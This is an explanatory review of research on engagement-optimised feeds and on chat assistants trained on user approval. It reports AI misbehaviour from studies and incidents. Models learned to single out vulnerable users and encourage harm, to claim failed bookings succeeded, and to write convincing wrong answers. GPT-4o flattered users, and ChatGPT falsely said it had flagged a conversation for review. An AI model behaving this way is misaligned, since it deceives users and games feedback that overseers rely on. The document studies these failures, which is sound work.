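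There is better evidence for the broader claim that feeds affect people. The 2023 paper cites research in which changes to recommendation algorithms affected people's moods, beliefs and preferences, and notes that platforms have had to demote angry posts and clickbait. Both kinds of content earn clicks immediately, so their spread fits the simpler explanation at least as well as Russell's. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, models how a feedback loop between users' behaviour and what a ranking makes visible can fuel misinformation and polarisation. Such a loop does not require planning. The evidence for the loops themselves is mixed, and Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, complain that almost every paper seems to define these ideas differently. The next section covers field experiments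 on political attitudes, which test how a feed affects people more directly than they test why it selects particular items.

When Russell's book came out, most recommenders were myopic, and YouTube's RL systems looked only hours or days ahead. Changing someone's politics probably takes longer. Suppose Bob has to see item B k times, at 0.4 clicks each time, before his tastes change. The condition for B to win is then

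γᵏ > 0.4

γ must exceed 0.91 for ten viewings and 0.99 for a hundred. If a hundred viewings raise his later clicks to only 0.61 a round instead of 0.9, γ must exceed 0.9995, which means a horizon of about 2,000 rounds. A system that looks a few hours ahead could still learn to get him hooked on a series this evening.

Noise is a weaker objection than zdgroff supposed, at least for companies that compare whole versions of a feed. By the usual statistical standards, about 38,000 people in each group are enough to detect a rise from 0.60 to 0.61 in the chance of a click, and large platforms have hundreds of millions of users. Russell's mechanism is therefore possible, and longer horizons would make it more likely. But it has less support as an account of what feeds had done by 2019 than the explanation that feeds showed people what they were already inclined to click.

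### Which preferences count

Suppose a feed does change Bob's preferences. In January he would rather mend his tap than read about celebrities. By December he loves celebrity quarrels and sincerely rates his evenings 8 out of 10, although in January he would have rated the same evenings 3. Appealing to his reflective judgement doesn't settle whether his earlier or later preferences are right, because the feed has changed that judgement too.

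If we judge the system by what Bob wanted in January, every later change in him counts as damage, including what he learned from the news. But a system that can make people content with whatever it supplies will always do well if we judge it by what Bob wants in December. Acemoglu and colleagues avoid this problem because the user in their model is simply wrong about a product whose quality never changes.

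One compromise is to ask how Bob would have changed without the feed. In their simulation, Carroll and colleagues used a feed of random items to stand in for having no recommender. The 2023 paper mentions other candidates, such as showing posts in chronological order, using a competitor's feed or leaving the platform. Each could give a different answer, and people might become more polarised even without the system, so choosing a baseline already involves making part of the moral judgement.

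Another approach is for Facebook to ask Bob how much time he wants to spend there next month, take his answer into account, and later ask whether he approves of how he has changed. If he approves both before and after, that is good evidence in the feed's favour, but if he approves only afterwards, the feed may have caused his approval.

How the change came about may also matter. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it has been persuaded rather than manipulated. For example, a person might ask a recommender to get them interested in mathematics. By that standard, a feed could change Bob a great deal without wronging him. But few people understand a feed well enough to agree to such a specific influence.

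### The cost of prevention

Myopic training, which rewards a system only for immediate results, removes the most direct incentive to change users, but it also removes the benefits of looking ahead. Platforms first considered long-term rewards partly to reduce clickbait, which does well on immediate clicks. Myopic training is also an incomplete fix. The myopic feed in Carroll and colleagues' simulation still changed its users, and selecting between versions of a system can bring long-term incentives back.

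To counter that selection, Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which repeatedly moves learners between copies of the environment so that none collects the rewards of changes it caused. This reduced cooperation in their tests to nearly the level of ordinary myopic learners, but it did not work in the news simulation.

A designer can also try to hide the incentive from a system that plans ahead. For example, the designer could reward it for the clicks that a model of Bob's original tastes predicts, so that changing his tastes would earn nothing. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that if Bob became interested in politics on his own, the feed would go on treating him as uninterested. Updating the model from his behaviour would solve that problem but restore the incentive. Hiding the incentive also doesn't prevent a feed from changing people by accident. Krueger and colleagues often consider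 that an advantage, because they don't want to block changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest using a model without RL to represent the user's interests and RL models to represent other groups, such as video makers. They did not test this, and a model trained to plan for video makers might still gain by changing what viewers like.

Penalties on preference shifts let a system plan ahead but discourage it from changing people's preferences in unusual ways. They reduce engagement, and they require someone to specify which changes are safe, since they apply to all others. If Bob discovered opera through his feed and loved it, but that change wasn't listed as safe, the penalty would discourage the feed from doing the same for anyone else.

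## Whether feeds ranked by engagement give people what they want

Even a platform that aimed only to please its users would have to work out what they want, mostly from what they do. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host can't tell from this whether the guest loves crisps and wants more, or hopes the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

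Their model shows how this can hurt users even when the platform's only aim is to help them. In the model, each user has two ways of deciding. *System 1* is impulsive. Whenever an item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. *System 2* is reflective. It decides whether to open the app and, when system 1 has not taken over, whether to stop. The model treats system 2's preferences as what the user really wants.

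Suppose each item is worth v to Bob while he is still interested, and W is what he could gain by spending the time elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that he stays interested. Once his interest runs out he gains nothing more from the feed, but each item has a probability p of appealing to system 1 and keeping him there. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. On average,

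items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to Bob = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items Bob is glad to see, and the second covers the items he sees because he can't stop. If the total value would be negative, Bob's system 2 foresees this and he doesn't open the app.

In this invented example, W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, so Bob wants to see ten items. Engineers then make the feed steadily more moreish. In the third column, nothing else changes. In the last column, the items also get better, with v rising to 1.5 + 0.4p.

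| Moreishness p | Items per visit, if Bob visits | Value to Bob, same quality | Value to Bob, rising quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.85 | 15.7 | Bob quits | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 19 | Bob quits | Bob quits |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and quality stays the same, Bob views 27% more items but gets a quarter as much value. The engineers see only longer visits, so they carry on until Bob abruptly quits. If quality rises too, the value to Bob first goes up and then falls, much like the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The engineers see visits of the same length in both cases. A visit of 14 items could even be entirely good for Bob. If p were 0 and q rose to about 0.93, he would view 14 items because he wanted to, and they would be worth 7 to him.

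Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in both of the table's cases, the feed with the longest visits gives the user exactly zero value. Bob is no worse off than without the app, but only because he accurately predicts how a visit will go. Someone who underestimates the pull of the next item could end up worse off. In this model, system 2 alone decides whether to open the app, so return visits are better evidence of value than time per visit. That gives some support to ranking systems that reward return visits, as long as people don't also open the app on impulse.

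### Holding the attention of a rational user

*Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2024) reaches a similar result for a user with no impulsive side. The user needs information to make a decision, and the platform earns more the longer he pays attention.

Bob, a hypothetical user, must decide whether to repair or replace his boiler, and thinks each option equally likely to be right. In the paper's example, he gains 1 from the right choice, loses 1 from the wrong one, and loses 2 for each unit of time he waits, which I will call an hour. He can absorb only so much information per hour, so the feed can offer him shallow advice soon or decisive advice later.

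| | Accuracy of the advice | Average wait | Expected gain from the choice | Cost of waiting | Net value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feed for Bob | 73% | 7 minutes | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| More engaging feed | 92% | 24 minutes | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

Bob will wait for the more engaging feed's advice, because 0.02 is better than the zero he would expect from guessing. Until the advice arrives, he knows no more than when he started, so he has the same reason to keep waiting. The feed can keep making its advice a little rarer and more decisive, until he gains nothing by using the feed.

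Hébert and Zhong prove that this holds much more generally. A platform that maximises engagement leaves the user no better off than if he had decided without it. It shows him mostly irrelevant items and a few highly informative ones, and he ends up with more extreme beliefs than he would have chosen to acquire.

The result depends on the platform knowing the user's preferences perfectly and completely controlling the information he gets. Hébert and Zhong describe this as the state that platforms aim to reach with unlimited data and computing power. When they restrict how far any single item can change the user's beliefs, he can keep some of the benefit, and under certain conditions he keeps all of it. In this model, limits on the platform's power protect the user. This is close to the claim that stronger optimisation is worse for people, but the limits are on how much content can change beliefs,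 not on how well an algorithm learns.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's feed shows people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

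The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this: all tweets | +0.06 |
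| Reader wants to see tweets like this: political tweets | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. If the ratings were normally distributed, an effect of 0.06 standard deviations would mean that a random ranked tweet would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be about 45%. Since Twitter's ranking was known to increase time on the platform, the overall result looks like a relative gap. For political tweets, ranking lowered stated preference.

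These results each describe a single feed at one point in time. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and rating twenty tweets one by one differs from scrolling past them. People also often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so it influenced the chronological feed too.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Stated preferences are therefore also a proxy for what people want, since someone who wants to see only tweets that agree with him may not, on reflection, want to be that badly informed. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per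 person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so a platform with more tweets might find civil ones from opponents that people would welcome.

People's behaviour may differ from their preferences partly because they reply to things they dislike. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that the algorithm on X (formerly Twitter) favours posts that conflict with users' explicit values. The researchers suggest that this happens because users argue with such posts.

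Satisfaction with a whole feed is a different outcome from wanting individual posts. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people about what they wanted and built feeds from their answers. Participants preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time, preferred a baseline feed 29% of the time, and had no preference 23% of the time. Feeds built by a structured manual method did not reliably beat the baseline (33% to 28%). Apparently, a feed can satisfy people more than a standard one does, but how designers ask people what they want matters. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, also concludes that ranking by stated preferences could complement ranking by engagement and improve satisfaction.

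### Political attitudes

Whether a feed changes people's politics is a separate question from whether they like the feed. Someone may enjoy a feed that makes them hate their neighbours, or learn something important from one that annoys them.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment by Meta and outside academics on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. For three months, the researchers replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for a randomly chosen group of volunteers. Time spent fell by about 21% on Facebook and 11% on Instagram. The volunteers saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political knowledge and views on issues did not change significantly.

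Neither did *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The margin of error was about ±0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or roughly 0.03 a year, so the experiment rules out a large effect on individuals but could have missed one nearly as big as a typical year's growth.

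Two related experiments also found no effect on polarisation. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, and the other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). In the first experiment, 193,880 people agreed to take part, only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation.

Critics objected to the comparison with a chronological feed. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of internal documents, argued that the experiment came too late because by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would flood a chronological feed (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that such a feed is a poor baseline in any case, since one made up only of friends' original posts would probably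 perform very differently.

A later experiment on X supports Haugen's point. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could test the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

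| Outcome, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | no significant effect |
| View that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | no significant effect |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | no significant effect |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | no significant effect | no significant effect |
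| Wellbeing | no significant effect | no significant effect |

The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and fewer by news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. Even in chronological order, their feeds would then have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off keep following the accounts it led them to, which may be why turning it off changes so little. Three times as many people took part in the test of switching off as in the test of switching on, so a small sample doesn't explain the null result for switching off.

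However, the two halves involved different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much control they want over what they see. The conservative direction of the change is also evidence about X in 2023, not about engagement ranking in general. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences.

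In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found that reordering people's feeds affected polarisation. They recruited 1,256 X users in the summer before the 2024 election and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic behaviour. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven days, it moved these posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others.

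On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than people whose feeds had not changed, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate these changes with about three years of the national trend. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, out of 100, while scrolling. These emotional effects had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

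The experiments changed different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the findings of no effect on polarisation. Switching to a chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds other political content, and the effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the hostile posts and cut them by 91%. Politics also made up about a third of the posts their participants saw, compared with about 14% on Facebook in 2020. They surveyed participants the day after the experiment, so they can't tell whether the warmer feelings lasted.

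Piccardi and colleagues found that demoting hostile posts had no significant effect on engagement, but their experiment was too small to show that platforms could do this without losing engagement. People who saw fewer hostile posts favourited posts at a rate of 4.15%, compared with 4.96% in the control group. With only a few hundred people in each group, this fall of about a sixth was not statistically significant. A company would care about a much smaller fall, since Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in time spent as meaningful.

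### Leaving altogether

Most experiments on wellbeing remove the whole platform instead of changing its ranking. In 2018, economists paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the US midterm elections. The sample was 2,743 people, according to Space Daily's *When economists paid about 2,800 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts* (2026). Subjective wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. A broad index of political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations, but much of that drop came from a question about what news people had seen. The measures of affective polarisation did not change significantly.

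Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, repeated the test on a larger scale before the 2020 election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid about a quarter of the participants to stay away for six weeks and the rest to stay away for only the first of those weeks. Everyone then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Six weeks away from Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks away from Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

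The improvement from leaving Facebook is less than a quarter of that from an average psychological intervention, according to a figure that Allcott and colleagues cite. Phone data showed that people spent most of the time they gained from leaving Facebook, and all of the time they gained from leaving Instagram, on other apps, so the experiment largely compares Facebook and Instagram with their competitors. If those apps also rank by engagement, the experiment would not detect any harm that they all share.

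Cutting down on app use has similarly small effects. When Allcott and other economists paid people to use a group of apps less for three weeks, their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. When the economists let people set their own limits, their wellbeing rose by 0.04, which was not distinguishable from zero.

Other evidence suggests no benefit. PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* describes a review that pooled past experiments and found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. A pooled result can be consistent with a true effect as small as 0.06, so the disagreement may be only about whether the benefit is tiny or absent. Most of the experiments also come from a few rich countries. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics is running a larger test, described in its *Testing the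 casual impact of social media reduction around the globe*. The center is asking people in 23 countries to cut their use for two weeks. It expects more than 8,000 participants and will continue collecting data through 2026.

These experiments also remove one person at a time, while everyone else stays. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, Sunstein (2026) considers a possible "product trap", in which people use a platform because others do, although they would prefer that nobody did. Someone who quits alone loses touch with his friends and may feel no better, even if all of them would be happier without the platform. His return would then be poor evidence that he is glad the platform exists.

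### Ranking compared with no ranking

Milli et al., Guess et al. and Gauthier et al. each compared a ranked feed with a chronological one, Piccardi et al. changed what the ranking favoured, and the deactivation studies compared having a platform with not having it. The argument about RL concerns what happens when a platform gets better at raising the same measure. None of these field experiments isolates that, because none compared a weaker optimiser with a stronger one. Twitter's ranker in 2023 also worked mainly by predicting ten kinds of engagement, which doesn't require RL.

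Comparing only two feeds also can't show whether a feed's value rises and then falls as it becomes more engaging. In the last column of Bob's table, a feed with p = 0.8 is worth 4.2 to him, while one with no moreishness is worth 5. A researcher who compared only those two would conclude that making the feed more engaging had harmed him, and would miss the better feed between them. If the researcher compared p = 0 with p = 0.5 instead, they would conclude that engagement was good for Bob. Likewise, Milli and colleagues' finding that people slightly prefer ranked tweets doesn't tell us whether a stronger ranker would please them more or less.

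*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closest to a test. It reports a controlled experiment that varied how much a ranking rewarded engagement and how much it was personalised to the user. Combining engagement rewards with personalisation increased polarisation and the reading of ideologically extreme items. But giving engagement more weight changes the objective, whereas better RL would pursue an unchanged objective more effectively.

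Experiments on individuals also miss how ranking changes the supply of posts. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what everyone can see. If politicians have learned to write angrier posts because a ranked feed promotes such posts, the chronological feed will contain them too, and a comparison of the two feeds will understate the effect of ranking.

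A direct test would train several versions of a feed on the same engagement reward, giving some more training or a longer planning horizon. It would assign whole communities to each version, so that the people who post could adapt too. After some months, researchers would ask users what they wanted to see, how satisfied they were and how they felt about their lives. If the more optimized versions got more engagement but less favorable answers, that would be evidence of an absolute loss.

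## Assistants and companions trained on users' reactions

A feed chooses from what other people have made, while a chat assistant writes something new for each user, who can immediately say whether they like it. Developers therefore get a more direct signal of approval than viewing time, and the model has far more ways to increase it.

Developers usually turn approval into a reward through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which uses a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. A thumbs-up click rates only a single answer. Developers can train a model to predict the click, or use an algorithm that makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. They can also ignore ratings and count an answer as good if the user kept talking.

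An answer can win approval without being helpful. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between what developers want, such as a correct answer, what a person with limited time believes is correct, and what a reward model predicts. Suppose Bob asks whether he can screw a copper pipe directly on to a galvanised steel one. An assistant that says yes may get a thumbs-up, because the joint holds that afternoon. The steel then slowly corrodes and the joint eventually leaks, too late to affect the rating.

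### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to a new version of its GPT-4o model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this kind of excessive agreement *sycophancy*.

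During RL, OpenAI rates each answer on several signals, including whether it is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

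For example, Bob, pleased with his tap, might ask whether he should quit his job tomorrow and become a plumber.

| Answer | Main reward | Predicted thumbs-up | Total if clicks have weight 0 | Total if clicks have weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take an evening course first | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Follow your dream | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The flattering answer scores higher once the weight on clicks exceeds 0.75. If three changes each have the same effect as adding 0.3 to that weight, one or two of them won't change which answer scores higher, but all three together will. OpenAI reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

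OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's researchers were studying problems related to sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. The company released the model because users had responded well. The live trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured clicks, preferences and usage, and a model that had learned to please users would be expected to do well on those measures.

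OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when its metrics looked good, and planned an extra trial stage for volunteers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

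This is the clearest public case of a leading assistant getting worse after its developer gave users' reactions more influence over training. But it is weak evidence about the effect of the clicks themselves, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison of the model with and without the new reward.

The problem continued after the reversal. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. For nearly a month, around May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks's belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI, it falsely told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review.

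### Finding the users who can be manipulated

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when users' reactions are the main reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the model on those ratings.

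| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation | Support for giving in | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user asks whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
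| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% did, and gave those users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their worst impulses, while giving everyone else sound advice. It could do this even when the backgrounds didn't describe those users as gullible.

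In a simplified case, 2 users in 100 approve only of encouragement and the other 98 approve only of sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns 98 thumbs-up, one that encourages everyone earns 2, and one that tells the groups apart and gives each what it approves of earns all 100. RL pushes the model towards telling them apart, but this raises the average rating by only two percentage points over giving everyone sound advice, so a developer who watches the average would hardly notice.

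Standard tests also largely missed the harmful behaviour. The models that targeted 2% of users scored about the same for sycophancy and toxicity as before training. Mixing in safety examples improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This worked in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead used deception to talk users out of their trips.

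The researchers wrote the situations and decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment can't show how many real people approve of advice that harms them. They also acknowledge that the setting about trying something harmful was unrealistic. They did establish that a simple training method can find a small vulnerable group if one exists. The method didn't need a long planning horizon, since the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When they tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm.

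### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Wen and colleagues trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked real people to judge the answers. The 35 judges of the reading task had three minutes per answer, and the 10 programming students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run the code. Each group judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and earned more for judging correctly.

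Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could compare approval with accuracy. Accuracy barely changed in any of the three tests, while approval and the share of wrong answers that people accepted both rose.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
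| Reading, the public's preferences between chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the reading model supported its wrong answers with more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote hard-to-read code that passed the few tests people thought to run. In one case, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written by the model before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set, and its errors were easier to spot.

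As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead. Accuracy improved, and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. How misleading the models became therefore depended on the reward used in RL.

Approval rose while accuracy stayed the same, so the gap is relative if we measure only accuracy. It is an absolute loss for someone who checks an answer for three minutes and acts on it if it seems right, because he misses more mistakes. However, the models were small by today's standards, and people with more time or better tools might have caught more errors.

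### Companions rewarded for longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model to recognise engaging replies without asking anyone to rate them. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K = 2, the first eight replies in a conversation with ten chatbot replies would count as engaging and the last two would not.

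The company had the chatbot draft four replies to each message and showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest, rather than using RL to change the chatbot itself. Picking the best of several drafts is a simpler way to optimise the same reward, and Gao and colleagues found that this method can also over-optimise it.

Chai tested three reward models on new users for 30 days. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether they would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether they would do both.

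| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back, so even two measures of engagement can rank rewards differently. A reward model trained on a measure of approval, the top rating of four stars, lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which was within the margin of error.

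Stronger optimisation of the same reward produced more engagement. With ten times as much training data for the reward model, the gain in conversation length was about 11 percentage points larger, and choosing from 16 drafts instead of 4 lengthened conversations by a further 14%. These comparisons are half of the experiment that would settle the question for feeds, since they strengthen optimisation while holding the objective fixed. The other half is measuring whether users were happier, lonelier or glad of the time they had spent, and the company reported nothing about that.

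Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer and come back because they enjoy the conversation. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, return visits are good evidence of value as long as people don't open the app on impulse. That condition is doubtful for a companion that is available at any hour to someone who feels lonely.

### What a thumbs-up misses

Anthropic has compared users' ratings with signs of harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt the assistant's moral judgements in place of their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

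The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words in ways that didn't reflect their values, such as by sending a partner a message it had drafted. Many of those users said they regretted what they had done.

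This pattern suggests that users can use a thumbs-down to report a harm they have noticed, but not a delusion they still believe. When Brooks complained to OpenAI, one of its replies encouraged him to give incorrect or problematic answers a thumbs-down. He could have done so by then, but he had no reason to a few weeks earlier, when he still believed the delusion.

Users rated whole conversations, however, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same message. A reward model also doesn't necessarily copy the faults of raw clicks. Anthropic trained one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and Sharma and colleagues tested it on 360 prompts written to invite bad answers. When they selected the answer it scored highest from up to 32, the share of harmful answers neither rose nor fell much.

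Experiments give a better idea of what people would have preferred. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and it also reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. An earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives details of two of them. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where readers of an online forum had judged them to be wrong, then read an AI's verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table compares people whose AI took their side with people whose AI did not.

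| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (7-point scale) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (7-point scale) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

People preferred the AI that made them less willing to repair a relationship. A developer who rewarded ratings or return visits would encourage the AI to behave this way.

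However, the comparison exaggerates the dilemma. The researchers had told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and few people enjoy being judged that way for eight rounds. An assistant that listened and then asked how the other person saw things might have earned ratings as good as the flattering chatbot's. Also, nobody could say who should apologise in the conflicts from people's own lives.

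The researchers also produced the flattery with instructions rather than by training on ratings. For the imagined disputes, they took the flattering answers from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so some sycophancy was present months before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

### Dependence and loneliness

If people rate flattering answers highly and come back for more, we might expect heavy users to do worse than light ones. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, looked for signs of this in more than 3 million conversations, a survey with 4,076 responses and a 28-day trial with 981 people. Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, and a small group had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The heaviest users, such as the top tenth, showed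 more signs of emotional dependence and reported less contact with other people.

This doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may simply talk to ChatGPT more. The trial doesn't resolve the question either, because the researchers randomly assigned the version of ChatGPT and the instructions for using it, but not the total time people spent on it. People who began the trial lonelier also tended to finish it worse off.

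Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, dealt with this problem by taking assistants away. They paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Most participants (84.4%) said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than for company.

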